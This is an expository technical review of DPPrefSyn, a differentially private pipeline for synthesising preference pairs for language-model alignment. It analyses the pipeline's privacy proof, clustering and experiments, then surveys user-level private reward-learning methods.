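Gao and Yang presented DPPrefSyn at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It combines a common low-dimensional subspace, clusters, linear reward models and central differential privacy. It outputs synthetic preference pairs, which a developer can use to train any language model with no further loss of privacy. The privacy guarantee covers the whole record (the prompt, both responses and the choice).

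### From private comparisons to synthetic pairs

The pipeline has five steps:

1. A public embedding model turns each prompt, joined to one of its responses, into a vector of 1,024 numbers. Subtracting the rejected response's vector from the chosen one's leaves one vector per comparison.
2. Private PCA picks 20 directions, and the pipeline projects every vector onto them.
3. Private k-means sorts the projected vectors into five clusters.
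4. DP-SGD fits a linear reward model with 20 weights to each cluster that is large enough.
5. A chat model writes five responses to each of many public prompts. For each prompt, the pipeline draws a cluster at random, in proportion to cluster size, and scores the responses with that cluster's reward model. The highest-scoring response becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring response the rejected one. If their scores differ by less than 0.5, the pipeline discards the pair.

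Gao and Yang use public prompts so they can use the whole privacy budget on preferences. They test the pipeline on three private datasets: 14,167 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteers' conversations with an assistant; 160,800 from Anthropic-HH, the helpfulness and harmlessness data that Cho and Sun also used; and 92,858 from TL;DR, the Reddit summaries. LLaMA-7B-chat generates the responses in the main experiments.

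The direction of the subtraction matters. In the necklace example, a vote for the long answer gives (0.8, −0.4) and a vote for the short answer gives (−0.8, 0.4). Gao and Yang reason that people with similar tastes choose in similar directions, so their vectors should lie close together.

### Choosing 20 directions privately

Ordinary PCA can expose a record, because one unusual vector can tilt the principal directions. DPPrefSyn uses a private version that Amin, Dick and colleagues developed in *Differentially Private Covariance Estimation*. It estimates the principal directions separately from the eigenvalues, which measure the spread along each direction. *Multivariate Mean Comparison under Differential Privacy* (2021) describes a variant that splits the privacy budget equally among $d+1$ parts. The algorithm adds Laplace noise (random noise whose distribution peaks sharply at zero) to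 the eigenvalues and draws the directions one after another.

Each draw uses the exponential mechanism, which picks an option at random but makes good options exponentially more likely. Here a good direction is one along which the vectors are long. If every vector $x_i$ has length at most 1, the standard mechanism draws a unit vector $u$ with density proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\frac{\varepsilon'}{2}\sum_{i=1}^n (u^\top x_i)^2\Big),$$

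where $\varepsilon'$ is the budget for that draw. Replacing one record changes the sum by at most 1, which limits how much the density can change. The next draw considers only directions perpendicular to those already drawn. A referee for NeurIPS, which published the method in 2019, noted that it should beat simple noise addition when the data are few or the privacy requirement is strict.

*High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Differentially Private PCA* (2025) describes the private first component as the true one plus a noise term. With 1,024 features and OpenAssistant's 14,167 comparisons, the noise is probably overwhelming. Suppose the average squared length of the vectors along their strongest direction is $\lambda$, and that they vary little along any other single direction. If $t$ is the squared component of the drawn vector along the strongest direction, its density is proportional to

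$$t^{-1/2}\,(1-t)^{(d-3)/2}\,e^{\varepsilon' n \lambda t/2}.$$

The middle factor arises because almost all directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to any given one. The exponential can outweigh it only if $\varepsilon' n\lambda$ exceeds $d - 3 = 1{,}021$. PCA receives 0.5 of an overall $\varepsilon$ of 4. Splitting this equally among 20 directions and one release of the eigenvalues leaves about 0.024 per draw, so $\varepsilon' n\lambda$ is $337\lambda$. Since $\lambda$ cannot exceed 1, this is below the threshold whatever the data look like. In Anthropic-HH the product is about $3{,}830\lambda$, so a single direction would have to account for at least 27% of the largest possible squared length to meet the condition.

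By this calculation, the 20 directions for OpenAssistant are hardly better than random ones. The pipeline may still work if the difference vectors vary mainly along a few directions, because 20 random directions pick up mixtures of those few, and vectors that were far apart mostly stay far apart. But random projection shrinks the vectors to about 14% of their length, so noise in the later steps has a larger effect unless the developer rescales them. Random projection also uses no privacy budget, so it would be an obvious baseline for private PCA, but Gao and Yang compare private PCA only with no projection.

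Even exact PCA can discard a direction that people care about. Losing one such direction does little damage if responses hardly differ along it. For example, a direction with a standard deviation of 0.05 and a reward weight of 3 typically changes the reward gap by only 0.15. But PCA discards 1,004 directions, and a hundred independent ones like this would together typically change the gap by 1.5.

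Without centring, PCA ignores which response people chose, because $(u^\top x)^2$ is the same for $x$ and $-x$. Centring could make matters worse. Gao and Yang take their implementation from OpenDP, an open-source library whose private PCA routine can also estimate the data's mean. If a developer subtracts that mean before looking for directions, and everyone always picks the response that is warmer by 0.5, the centred vectors have no variance along warmth. PCA then ranks warmth last, even though it predicts every choice.

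### Clustering around noisy centres

Ordinary k-means assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until little changes. *Differentially Private k-Means with Constant Multiplicative Error* (2018) explains that this is hard to make private because every round reads the data again and adds to the privacy loss, and the number of rounds can be very large in the worst case. The k-means++ method cannot be used unmodified because it picks actual records as starting centres.

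DPPrefSyn uses the method from *Differentially Private k-Means Clustering* (2015), by Su and co-authors, which fixes the number of rounds in advance. In each round, it computes the number of vectors in every cluster and their sum along each coordinate, adds noise to these quantities, and divides the noisy sum by the noisy count to get the new centre. If there are $p$ coordinates between $-b$ and $b$, and the method runs for $T$ rounds with a total budget of $\varepsilon_{\text{km}}$, each quantity receives Laplace noise of scale

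$$\frac{(pb+1)\,T}{\varepsilon_{\text{km}}}.$$

More rounds therefore mean more noise in each round. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, recommends balancing this noise against the risk of stopping before the clusters have settled, and mentions an implementation that runs five rounds by default. *FastLloyd* (2024) chooses the number of rounds with an error formula, as Su and co-authors do, but limits it to between two and seven. Five rounds are not always enough, as Su and co-authors attribute the method's poor results with many clusters to slow convergence.

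For OpenAssistant, k-means also receives 0.5 of the overall budget of $\varepsilon = 4$, and an average cluster has 2,833 comparisons. With 20 coordinates between −1 and 1, two rounds require a noise scale of 84, which moves each centre by about 0.19 in total. With five rounds, the centres move by about 0.47. At an overall $\varepsilon$ of 1, the k-means budget is four times smaller, so even with two rounds the centres would move by about 0.75. If the projected vectors are typically 0.5 long, that much noise largely determines the clusters. Clusters in Anthropic-HH are eleven times as large, so two rounds at $\varepsilon = 4$ would move the centres by less than 0.02. A tighter coordinate range would reduce all these errors.

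### Where the budget goes

After PCA and k-means, 3 of the 4 units of $\varepsilon$ remain for the reward models. Gao and Yang keep these proportions at other privacy levels, so at $\varepsilon = 1$ PCA and k-means get 0.125 each and the reward models get 0.75. At $\varepsilon = 4$, they also tried giving PCA 0.7 and k-means 0.3, and the reverse, and the win rate on OpenAssistant stayed between 11.6% and 11.9%.

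DP-SGD makes four passes over each cluster, using about four comparisons per step and a clipping threshold of 1. A cluster of $n_k$ comparisons therefore takes $n_k$ steps, each of which samples a fraction $4/n_k$ of the cluster. A smaller cluster takes fewer steps, which reduces its privacy loss, but each step samples a larger fraction of its comparisons, which increases the loss by more. With equal noise, the smallest cluster therefore has the largest privacy loss and determines how much noise all the clusters need.

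To limit that loss, Gao and Yang drop every cluster with fewer than $n/(K+4)$ comparisons. For OpenAssistant, this minimum is 14,167/9, or about 1,574. With this minimum, they set the standard deviation of the noise to 0.566 times the clipping threshold.

The rule can leave minority tastes without a reward model. With $K = 5$, a cluster needs more than 11% of all comparisons to get one. Because the limit is a share of the data, a larger dataset doesn't help. In Anthropic-HH, the pipeline would drop a cluster of 17,000 comparisons, which is more than enough to estimate 20 weights. In the worst case, four clusters fall just short and the pipeline discards 44% of the data. Gao and Yang do not say how often the rule applied in their experiments. A less strict pipeline would base the minimum cluster size on the noise a cluster can tolerate, and would train smaller clusters for fewer steps or with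 more noise.

Their $\delta$ is $1/n$, but Abadi and colleagues recommend a $\delta$ smaller than $1/n$. The guarantee also covers only individual comparisons, so it gives little protection to an annotator who contributed many.

### Gaps in the privacy proof

Gao and Yang prove that PCA, k-means and the training of the reward models together satisfy $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy, and argue that everything else uses only public data or differentially private outputs. But the pipeline draws clusters in proportion to their size, which requires counting the private comparisons in each cluster. Algorithm 1 divides these counts by $n$ without adding noise, although Gao and Yang call the result a private histogram. The k-means centres are differentially private, but assigning the original records to them and counting the records in each cluster uses the private data again.

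The resulting leak is small as long as the developer publishes only the synthetic pairs, not the counts. Each pair reveals at most a random draw from the cluster shares, and one record barely changes those shares. With 52,000 public prompts and clusters just above the minimum size, the extra $\varepsilon$ is roughly 0.2. The rule for dropping clusters is a more serious exception. If a cluster has exactly 1,574 comparisons, adding one record causes it to be kept instead of dropped, so that record can determine whether the output contains any pairs from the cluster. This will rarely happen, but differential privacy has to hold for every dataset.

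Both problems can be solved with little or no extra privacy budget. The pipeline could reuse the noisy counts from the last round of k-means, which would require no extra budget, or add fresh Laplace noise to the cluster counts with ε = 0.1. Replacing a record can lower one count by 1 and raise another by 1, so the noise scale would be 20. The typical error would be about 28 comparisons, or 1% of an average OpenAssistant cluster.

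The proof also relies on parallel composition. Gao and Yang argue that the clusters are disjoint, so modifying one record affects only one reward model. As with the hospitals earlier, this argument fails if neighbouring datasets differ by replacing a record, because the new record may belong to a different cluster. If each model has $\varepsilon = 3$, basic composition guarantees only $\varepsilon = 6$ for the two affected models together, and $\varepsilon = 7$ instead of 4 for the whole pipeline.

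Their definition uses the phrase "differ by a single entry", which is ambiguous, and OpenDP measures the privacy loss of its PCA routine per changed record. A complete proof would need one definition for all the steps.

Fixing this would probably reduce accuracy only slightly. Giving each reward model 1.5 instead of 3 would bring the total back to 4, apart from a small adjustment to $\delta$. Gao and Yang use a share of 1.5 in their runs at an overall $\varepsilon$ of 2, which raises the noise multiplier only from 0.566 to 0.671. Those runs had a win rate of 11.0% on OpenAssistant, compared with 11.9% at $\varepsilon = 4$, even though they had only half as much budget for PCA and k-means.

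### What a cluster of comparisons represents

Since the pipeline doesn't use annotator identities, one person's comparisons can end up in all five clusters. Worse, because it clusters chosen-minus-rejected vectors, it uses the same choices both to form the groups and to estimate what each group prefers.

Suppose every annotator chooses by coin flip in the necklace comparison. Half the vectors are then (0.8, −0.4) and half are (−0.8, 0.4), and k-means with two clusters separates them perfectly. Everyone in one cluster appears to prefer long answers, and everyone in the other appears to prefer short ones. The same happens when users with one comparison each are assigned to clusters by likelihood.

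The problem extends beyond a single repeated pair. If the cluster centres have equal length and average to zero, each vector's inner product with its own centre is at least as large as with any other centre. These inner products average to zero, so the one with its own centre can't be negative. A reward model whose weights point towards a cluster's centre therefore never scores the rejected response above the chosen one in that cluster. Real centres will not meet these conditions exactly, but a cluster whose centre is far from zero compared with its spread will come close to this result.

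DPPrefSyn has no cap or penalty on the weights, so in a perfectly separable cluster only the limited number of training steps keeps them finite. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 2,833 steps, and ignoring the noise, the coin-flippers' cluster would end up with a reward gap of about 5.4 in the necklace comparison. Its reward model would then assign a 99.5% probability to the answer that its members picked by chance. Longer training would widen the gap, so the effect of the 0.5 threshold for discarding synthetic pairs also depends on the number of training steps.

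The inflated weights matter less for ranking responses, since doubling all the weights does not change the order. The ranking depends only on the direction of the weights, which in these clusters will often be close to that of the centre. If training starts from zero weights, its first step, before noise is added, is towards the cluster's average vector. The private centres might therefore work as reward weights themselves, and the developer could use the remaining privacy budget to improve them. Gao and Yang do not test this.

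An experiment with two simulated groups of annotators tested whether the clusters are meaningful. For each prompt from Alpaca, a public set of instructions, GPT-4 wrote one response for an elementary school pupil and one that only a PhD student in the field could understand. One group preferred the easy responses and the other preferred the difficult ones. K-means produced one cluster with 95.6% PhD-student preferences and another with 93.1% elementary-school preferences.

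The test used no privacy noise, and the two groups wanted opposite things in every pair. It shows that the embeddings capture the difference between simple and technical writing. It doesn't show that the method finds groups of people, because each annotator's group determined their choice. If annotators had picked at random, k-means would have separated votes for simple responses from votes for technical ones just as well. A more informative test would give each simulated annotator mixed tastes and several comparisons on different subjects, then check whether most of that annotator's comparisons fall in the same cluster at $\varepsilon = 4$.

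Clusters may also reflect subject matter. Two programming answers probably differ in other ways than two condolence letters do, so k-means could put comparisons of them in different clusters even if the same people made them. DPPrefSyn draws the cluster without looking at the public prompt, so it might score a condolence letter with weights fitted mainly to programming answers. Gao and Yang argue that changing the prompts does little harm because tastes are represented in the reward weights, not the features. That is plausible if a cluster consists of people with a stable taste, but less so if it consists of similar comparisons.

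### One language model from five reward models

DPPrefSyn mixes the synthetic pairs from all clusters and trains a single language model on them, so a minority doesn't get its own model. A cluster with 12% of the comparisons supplies about 12% of the pairs, apart from the effects of filtering. In a separate test with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that needs an explicit reward, Gao and Yang train one reward model per cluster and average their outputs. If these models are linear in the same features, their average is a single linear reward model with the averaged weights.

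The clusters can still be useful because they keep some disagreement in the synthetic data. Suppose 70% of the private choices favour detailed answers. A single reward model that always marks the highest-scoring response as preferred could make every pair favour detail, whereas two clusters drawn with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 preserve the split. This works even if the clusters come from the circular use of the choices, since the coin-flippers' two opposite clusters would cancel in the mixed data. But drawing each label from a single reward model's Bradley–Terry probability could have a similar effect.

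A developer could also keep the cluster labels and train five language models on the same private output. This is post-processing, so it adds no privacy loss, provided the cluster counts are private as well. Choosing a model for each user would be difficult, because the clusters group comparisons and a user's next question may belong to a different cluster.

### No accuracy guarantee for the whole pipeline

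Gao and Yang prove a theorem about privacy, but they prove no bound on how well the synthetic pairs reproduce the private preferences or on the quality of the language model trained on those pairs.

Bounds for the separate steps would be hard to combine. The error bounds for reward models in the previous section treat the choices as random, given the difference vectors. In DPPrefSyn, the choice helps determine a comparison's cluster, so within a cluster the choices no longer follow the Bradley–Terry model with that cluster's weights. DPPrefSyn also does not use either of the following private k-means methods. *Differentially Private k-Means with Constant Multiplicative Error* pursues a method whose total squared error is at most a constant times the best possible, plus a term that grows only like a power of $\log n$. It notes that an earlier private version of k-means++ has an additive term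 of order $n$, which is meaningless because any centres achieve that if the data lie in the unit ball.

Some private synthetic data come with an accuracy guarantee. Like DPPrefSyn, the algorithm in *Differentially Private Low-dimensional Synthetic Data from High-dimensional Datasets* (2023) starts with private PCA. Its guarantee bounds the Wasserstein distance between the synthetic and the real data, which is roughly how far one would have to move the points of one to match the other. That is the wrong target for DPPrefSyn, which deliberately uses different prompts and responses from those in the private data. A useful bound would limit how often the reward models rank two responses to a public prompt differently from how the private annotators would.

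The closest evidence is a test of the linear reward model on Anthropic-HH. It scored the preferred response higher in 66% of test comparisons, while a fully fine-tuned GPT-2 reward model did so in 62%. Gao and Yang don't explain how they choose which of the five clusters' models scores a test pair. This matters because assigning the pair to the nearest centre would require knowing the choice the model is supposed to predict.

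### Win rates against private fine-tuning

For the main experiments, Gao and Yang trained Pythia-2.8B, a small public language model, in two stages. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate the preferred responses, and DPO then trains it on the preference pairs. GPT-4o judged whether the trained model's answers were better than the preferred answers in the test data. The main competing method applies DP-SGD to the language model itself and trains on the real comparisons. The table gives the win rates after both stages, in per cent.

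| Dataset | Untrained model | Private fine-tuning, ε = 2 | Fine-tuning without privacy | DPPrefSyn, ε = 0.5 | DPPrefSyn, ε = 2 | DPPrefSyn without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 2.11 | 6.18 | 8.20 | 9.86 | 11.04 | 12.36 |
| Anthropic-HH | 12.14 | 37.02 | 38.72 | 55.08 | 56.48 | 57.53 |
| TL;DR | 11.64 | 62.02 | 64.52 | 67.50 | 68.54 | 72.20 |

DPPrefSyn beats private fine-tuning on all three datasets, most clearly on Anthropic-HH, where its win rate at $\varepsilon = 2$ is 56.48%, compared with 37.02% for private fine-tuning. Even at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, it beats non-private fine-tuning on the real data. In direct comparisons of the two methods' answers to OpenAssistant prompts, GPT-4o chose DPPrefSyn's 70% to 74% of the time.

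DPPrefSyn is private yet beats non-private training, so it must have some other advantage. Most of that advantage appears before the model is trained on any preference pairs. On Anthropic-HH at $\varepsilon = 2$, DPPrefSyn has a win rate of 55.21% after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 31.53% for private fine-tuning. DPO then adds 1.3 points for DPPrefSyn and 5.5 for private fine-tuning. During supervised fine-tuning, DPPrefSyn trains Pythia to imitate answers from LLaMA-7B-chat, a larger model already tuned for conversation. Gao and Yang acknowledge that this accounts for much of the gain.

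The two methods also use different amounts of data. Private fine-tuning uses half of the comparisons for each stage to simplify the privacy accounting, which leaves about 7,000 per stage for OpenAssistant. DPPrefSyn starts from 52,000 public Alpaca prompts. At $\varepsilon = 4$, its win rate was 11.85% with all the prompts, 9.55% with 10,000 and 9.44% with 5,000, all above the 6.12% for private fine-tuning.

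### How much comes from the response generator

Gao and Yang tried to separate the effect of better responses from the effect of their method, DPPrefSyn. In one test, LLaMA-7B-chat wrote new responses for the competitor too, a reward model ranked them, and the competitor used DP-SGD to train on the resulting pairs. This raised its win rate on OpenAssistant at $\varepsilon = 4$ from 6.12% to 9.52%, compared with 11.85% for DPPrefSyn. Stronger responses therefore explain about 59% of the original gap.

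In another test, DPPrefSyn used OpenAssistant prompts instead of Alpaca's, and its win rate fell to 10.39%. Gao and Yang compare this with the original competitor's 6.12%. But the improved competitor apparently also used OpenAssistant prompts, so the fairest comparison is with its 9.52%. With 712 test prompts, a gap of 0.9 points could easily be chance, and standard deviations between runs were often close to a point in these experiments. The gap also includes the benefit of training the language model without noise, which leaves little room for a benefit from clustering.

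Changing the generator had much larger effects than changing the privacy level. The next table gives win rates on OpenAssistant at $\varepsilon = 4$ for three other language models.

| Language model being trained | Before training | Private fine-tuning | DPPrefSyn, responses by Qwen-3-4B-Instruct | DPPrefSyn, responses by Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 48.17 | 54.92 | 86.52 | 51.69 |
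| Gemma-2-2B | 7.30 | 30.06 | 36.24 | 36.01 |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.15 | 45.79 | 60.25 | 42.28 |

With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the generator, DPPrefSyn loses to private fine-tuning for two of the three models. For Qwen-3-4B, switching the generator changes the win rate by 35 points, while removing all privacy noise raises the better of the two results by only 0.6 points. The noise may have little effect because the pipeline estimates preferences well despite it, or because the preferences hardly affect the result.

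One more baseline would help distinguish these explanations. The chat model could answer the public prompts, and the developer could train on randomly chosen responses or on pairs ranked by a public reward model. This baseline would satisfy $\varepsilon = 0$ because it uses no private comparisons. Gao and Yang's $\varepsilon = 0$ baseline is the language model with no further training, so it doesn't benefit from the generator. Only the improvement over a trained baseline would show what the private comparisons contribute.

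### Ablations

The experiments that remove or vary parts of the pipeline all use OpenAssistant at $\varepsilon = 4$. The win rate fell when Gao and Yang left out PCA. It rose when they went from one cluster to three, then stayed about the same with five and eight. These experiments hold the generator fixed, so they are better evidence for the design than the comparison with private fine-tuning. But they don't show that the clusters capture different groups of people, since several clusters would also do better than one if they only preserved the overall rate of disagreement.

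The other settings made little difference:

| Setting | Win rates after DPO |
|---|---|
| Dimensions after PCA: 10, 20, 30 | 11.01, 11.85, 11.49 |
| Responses per prompt: 3, 5, 8 | 10.93, 11.85, 11.29 |
| Minimum score gap: 0, 0.5, 1 | 11.26, 11.85, 9.16 |
| Embedding model: bge-large, mpnet, distilroberta | 11.85, 13.03, 12.22 |

The standard deviations between runs range from 0.5 to 1.0 points, so only the loss at a minimum gap of 1 is clearly larger than this variation. The default embedding model had the lowest average of the three. In a real deployment, comparing such settings would use the private data many times, so the developer would have to count each run against the privacy budget or tune on other data.

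### Membership inference on preference data

Gao and Yang also attacked the trained language models with a method that Feng and co-authors had designed for preference data. The attack predicts whether a particular prompt, with its preferred and rejected responses, was in the training data. Gao and Yang tested it on 1,000 OpenAssistant comparisons from the training data and 1,000 from the test data. They measured its success by AUC, the probability that the attack rates a random training record as more likely to have been in the training data than a random test record, so 50% corresponds to guessing.

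| Language model | Private fine-tuning, ε = 4 | Fine-tuning without privacy | DPPrefSyn, ε = 4 | DPPrefSyn without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 70.2 | 73.5 | 51.0 | 50.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 62.9 | 65.4 | 50.5 | 50.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 62.0 | 70.1 | 50.5 | 51.0 |

The DPPrefSyn columns are for responses by Qwen-3-4B-Instruct; those by Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave similar scores. The attack fails against DPPrefSyn even without noise, so the test doesn't measure the protection that the noise adds. The language model never reads a private prompt or response, so an attack that looks for memorised text in it can find almost nothing. Private records can influence the model only through 20 directions, the boundaries and sizes of five clusters, and 100 reward weights, each of which depends on thousands of comparisons.

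An attack that reaches an AUC of 70% on private fine-tuning is compatible with the privacy guarantee because, ignoring $\delta$, $\varepsilon = 4$ rules out only an AUC above 98%. The failed attack on DPPrefSyn does not replace a correct privacy proof. A stricter test would target the reward weights and cluster sizes directly, using an unusual comparison in a cluster close to the size limit, where a single record has the most influence.

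## Preference data that stay with users

DPPrefSyn protects one comparison at a time, which gives little protection to someone who made a hundred, because their comparisons tend to reflect the same taste. For example, this person might always pick the more conservative of two answers about politics, and their phone might apply randomised response at $\varepsilon = 1$ before sending each choice. Each report is true with probability 0.73, so one report reveals little. But about 73 of the 100 reports will favour the conservative answer, compared with about 27 for a person with the opposite taste. An observer who guesses the person's politics from the majority of the reports will be wrong less than once in a million cases.

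Under user-level privacy with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, what an observer sees can change their odds between any two complete sets of one user's choices by a factor of at most about 2.7.

### AUP-RLHF

*Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) protects all of a user's choices together but treats prompts and responses as public. In one of its examples, investment advisers rate a language model's recommendations, and their choices could reveal their strategies and appetite for risk.

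Randomised response can provide user-level privacy if the budget $\varepsilon$ is split equally among a user's $m$ choices, but the reports then contain very little information. With 1,000 users, 100 comparisons each and $\varepsilon = 1$, each report is true with probability 0.5025, and all 100,000 reports together contain as much information as 2.5 true choices. The developer would learn more by asking each user for one randomly chosen comparison at the full $\varepsilon$, which would give as much information as about 210 true choices.

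AUP-RLHF instead relies on a trusted party that sees the raw choices and trains a linear reward model with a modified form of DP-SGD. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a random batch of users and average the gradients of each user's comparisons, so that every user contributes one vector.
2. Test, with some added noise, whether the vectors lie close together. The average user must have at least 80% of the batch within a distance $\tau$, and otherwise training stops.
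3. Remove outliers. Drop users who have less than half of the batch within $2\tau$, keep those who have at least two thirds, and keep the others with a probability that rises from 0 to 1 in between.
4. Average the remaining vectors, add Gaussian noise proportional to $\tau$, and update the weights.

An average of $m$ gradients varies by only about $1/\sqrt m$, so $\tau$ and the noise can shrink as each user contributes more. The older method, user-wise DP-SGD, clips every user's average to a fixed length and scales the noise to that length, so its noise does not shrink as $m$ grows.

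Apart from constants and logarithms, the error of AUP-RLHF's reward weights is at most

$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{Nm}} + \frac{d\sqrt d}{\sqrt m\, N\varepsilon},$$

while the bound for randomised response is $d\sqrt m/(\sqrt N \varepsilon)$. Going from one comparison per user to 100 divides the first bound by 10 and multiplies the second by 10. Zhang, Lei and colleagues also prove a lower bound for every user-level method. It matches the first term of their upper bound, but its privacy term is smaller by a factor of $d$, so a better algorithm may exist.

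The theorem's formula for $\tau$ contains a large logarithm, so with 1,800 users and 1,000 features, $\tau$ falls below the largest possible distance between two users' gradients only when each user has several thousand comparisons. In practice a developer would choose a smaller $\tau$, which preserves privacy but removes more users.

Removing outliers can exclude a minority of users, because the method assumes a single set of reward weights for everyone. Suppose the users fall into two groups whose average gradients are more than $2\tau$ apart. If the smaller group makes up 10% of the batch, the average user has 82% of the batch nearby (0.9² + 0.1²), so training continues and step 3 drops the entire minority. If the smaller group makes up 20%, the average user has only 68% nearby, and training stops. AUP-RLHF therefore suits users who already agree, such as the members of one cluster.

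The experiments used preferences about film reviews from 2,500 users with ten comparisons each, and about Reddit summaries from 1,800 users with 50 each. On the summaries, AUP-RLHF added less noise than user-wise DP-SGD in 11 of 12 settings. With ten comparisons per user at $\varepsilon = 3$, for example, the noise was 0.175 against 0.809. The exception was $\varepsilon = 1$ with 50 comparisons per user (2.43 against 2.40). With the small Gemma model, AUP-RLHF's summaries beat those of the starting model 63% of the time at $\varepsilon = 8$ but only 39% at $\varepsilon = 3$, so preference training made the model worse under the stricter guarantee. The 1,800 users were probably artificial blocks of comparisons, because they account for 90,000 comparisons, nearly the whole dataset, and the paid workers who labelled it did thousands each. Such blocks would resemble one another more than real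 people do.

### A published subspace and private weights

A shared subspace offers another way to protect users. The server learns the matrix $B$ under user-level privacy and publishes it. Each user's device then fits the $r$ weights $w_i$ to that user's own comparisons. The weights stay on the device, so fitting them requires no added noise.

Ordinary differential privacy cannot describe this arrangement, since a personal reward model has to depend heavily on one person's data. If a user's model preferred the long necklace answer with probability 0.9, then at $\varepsilon = 1$ it would have to do so with probability at least 0.33 even if all of that user's choices had been reversed. Joint differential privacy therefore leaves out what a user receives about themselves. Let $A_{-i}$ be everything the algorithm gives to users other than $i$. For any two versions $D_i$ and $D_i'$ of user $i$'s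 data, and any data $D_{-i}$ from the others, it requires

$$P[A_{-i}(D_i, D_{-i}) \in S] \le e^\varepsilon P[A_{-i}(D_i', D_{-i}) \in S] + \delta.$$

The guarantee holds even if all the other users pool what they received. The usual way to achieve it is the billboard model, in which a server posts a differentially private output for everyone and each user combines it with their own data. *Privacy in Metalearning and Multitask Learning* (2024) proves that a subspace learned this way also works for newcomers. Because the learning is private, including a newcomer's data would have left the distribution of the subspace almost the same, so the subspace cannot be tailored to the original users.

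The protection ends once the weights leave the device. To rank candidate responses, a phone needs only the $r$ numbers $B^\top\phi(s,a)$ for each response, which the server can compute and send. But if the phone reports which response it picked, that report is new, unprotected preference data.

### Learning the subspace under privacy

Jain, Rush and colleagues (2021), in *Differentially Private Model Personalization*, give an algorithm for learning $B$ when each user has $m$ examples with numerical outcomes:

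1. For each user, multiply pairs of examples to form a $d \times d$ matrix, as in the eigenvector method of Kong and co-authors. Average the matrices, add noise, and take the top $r$ eigenvectors as a first estimate of $B$.
2. Take a fresh group of users, each of whom fits their own weights with $B$ held fixed.
3. Hold those weights fixed and solve a noisy least-squares problem for a better $B$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then publish $B$. Every user fits their final weights on examples that the earlier steps did not use.

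Each round uses different users, so the rounds do not add up to a larger privacy loss. Snedeker, Zhou and Bassily (2025), in *Private Model Personalization Revisited*, restate the resulting bound for weight vectors of length about 1. Without constants and logarithms, the excess squared prediction error is at most

$$\frac{d^3r^2}{\lambda_r^2N^2\varepsilon^2} + \frac{d}{\lambda_r^2Nm} + \frac{r}{m},$$

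where $\lambda_r$ again measures the strength of the weakest shared direction. Privacy affects only the first term, which shrinks with the square of the number of users. The last term, for the user's own weights, is the same as without privacy.

But the first term is large. With $d = 1024$, $r = 8$, evenly spread tastes and $\varepsilon = 1$, reducing it to 1, the error of always predicting zero, takes about 2.1 million users. Snedeker and colleagues replace step 3 with a noisy gradient step, which reduces the term by a factor of about $dr$ and lowers the number of users to about 23,000. But their method needs a starting subspace that overlaps with the true one, and by their bound, the private algorithm for finding it needs around 260,000 users in this example. A developer with comparisons from paid annotators could use those to find a starting subspace instead.

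Jain and colleagues simulated 50,000 users with ten examples each, using 50 features and two shared directions. Their private method's error at $\varepsilon \approx 5$ was close to that of the non-private version. A single private model for everybody still had a far higher error, even at $\varepsilon = 10$.

These algorithms are for linear regression, not for choices between two responses. Snedeker and colleagues list efficient methods for the logistic loss as an open problem. Jain and colleagues prove a bound that covers this loss, but their method must score every subspace in a fine grid, and that grid would contain more than $10^{400}$ candidates even in the small simulation.

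Step 1 may carry over more easily, because the eigenvector method also works for comparisons when the features are well behaved. The signal would exceed the noise above about 20,000 users with 20 features and two shared directions, and above about 30 million with 1,024 features and eight directions. A public projection to a few dimensions would therefore greatly reduce the number of users needed. These rough estimates assume difference vectors of length 1, reward gaps with a standard deviation of 1, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$.

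### Tastes that few people share

User-level privacy limits how much the subspace can reflect unusual tastes. If $B$ would have a 1% chance of containing a certain direction when one user's data are left out, then at $\varepsilon = 1$ including those data can raise the chance to at most 2.7%, however many comparisons the user contributes.

The same problem affects small groups. In the earlier example, most users shared one taste and a small group had another, perpendicular to it. Here $\lambda_rN$ is the number of people in the small group, and the privacy term in Snedeker and colleagues' bound is $d^2r/(\lambda_rN\varepsilon)^2$. With 1,024 features and $\varepsilon = 1$, this term falls below 1 only when the group has more than about 1,450 members. Another factor in the full bound raises that number when tastes are this uneven. Without privacy, 100 members with 50 comparisons each were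 enough for a fairly accurate estimate.

If the shared structure is missing a direction, a user can still correct for it on their own device. *Sample-Efficient Personalization* (2022) models each user's parameters as a low-rank part plus a sparse part, and protects the common matrix with user-level privacy. A user who cares about formality could use the sparse part to add a weight for that feature locally, but would have to learn the weight from their own comparisons alone.

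### Why clusters need more protection

If the server publishes $K$ reward models, a user's device can choose the most likely one locally without adding noise. But each cluster's weights come from several people's data, so the server has to add noise to them before publishing. The amount of noise depends on the number of people in the cluster, whereas the noise in a shared subspace is spread over all users.

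Suppose we use the noise level from the earlier example of a large and a small cluster, with two shared directions and $\varepsilon = 1$, and scale it up by $m$ to cover all of a user's choices. The privacy error in the predicted reward gaps is then about $98/N_k$ for a cluster of $N_k$ people, whatever the value of $m$. For ten people the error is 9.8, which makes the predictions useless when true gaps have a standard deviation of 1. If each person has 50 comparisons, fitting two weights on their own device gives an error of only 0.44.

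With five comparisons per person, the local fit has an error of 1.4, while a cluster of 1,000 people has a total error of about 0.11. Clusters are therefore most useful for people with few comparisons and common tastes. Neither method helps people much if they have few comparisons and rare tastes. A technique like AUP-RLHF's could reduce the noise within a cluster, since the cluster's members should have similar gradients.

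### One round of clustered federated learning

In federated learning, devices send the server model updates instead of data. Ghosh, Yin and colleagues (2020), in *An Efficient Framework for Clustered Federated Learning*, extend this to $K$ models. Applied to reward models, one round would go as follows:

1. The server sends all $K$ reward models to a random selection of users.
2. Each device computes the loss of every model on its user's comparisons and picks the model with the lowest loss.
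3. The device computes a gradient for that model, or trains the model for a few steps. It returns the result together with the number of the chosen cluster.
4. The server combines the updates separately for each cluster.

A version in *Communication-Efficient Clustered Federated Learning in Non-IID Wireless Networks* (2026) also has each device return its number of examples.

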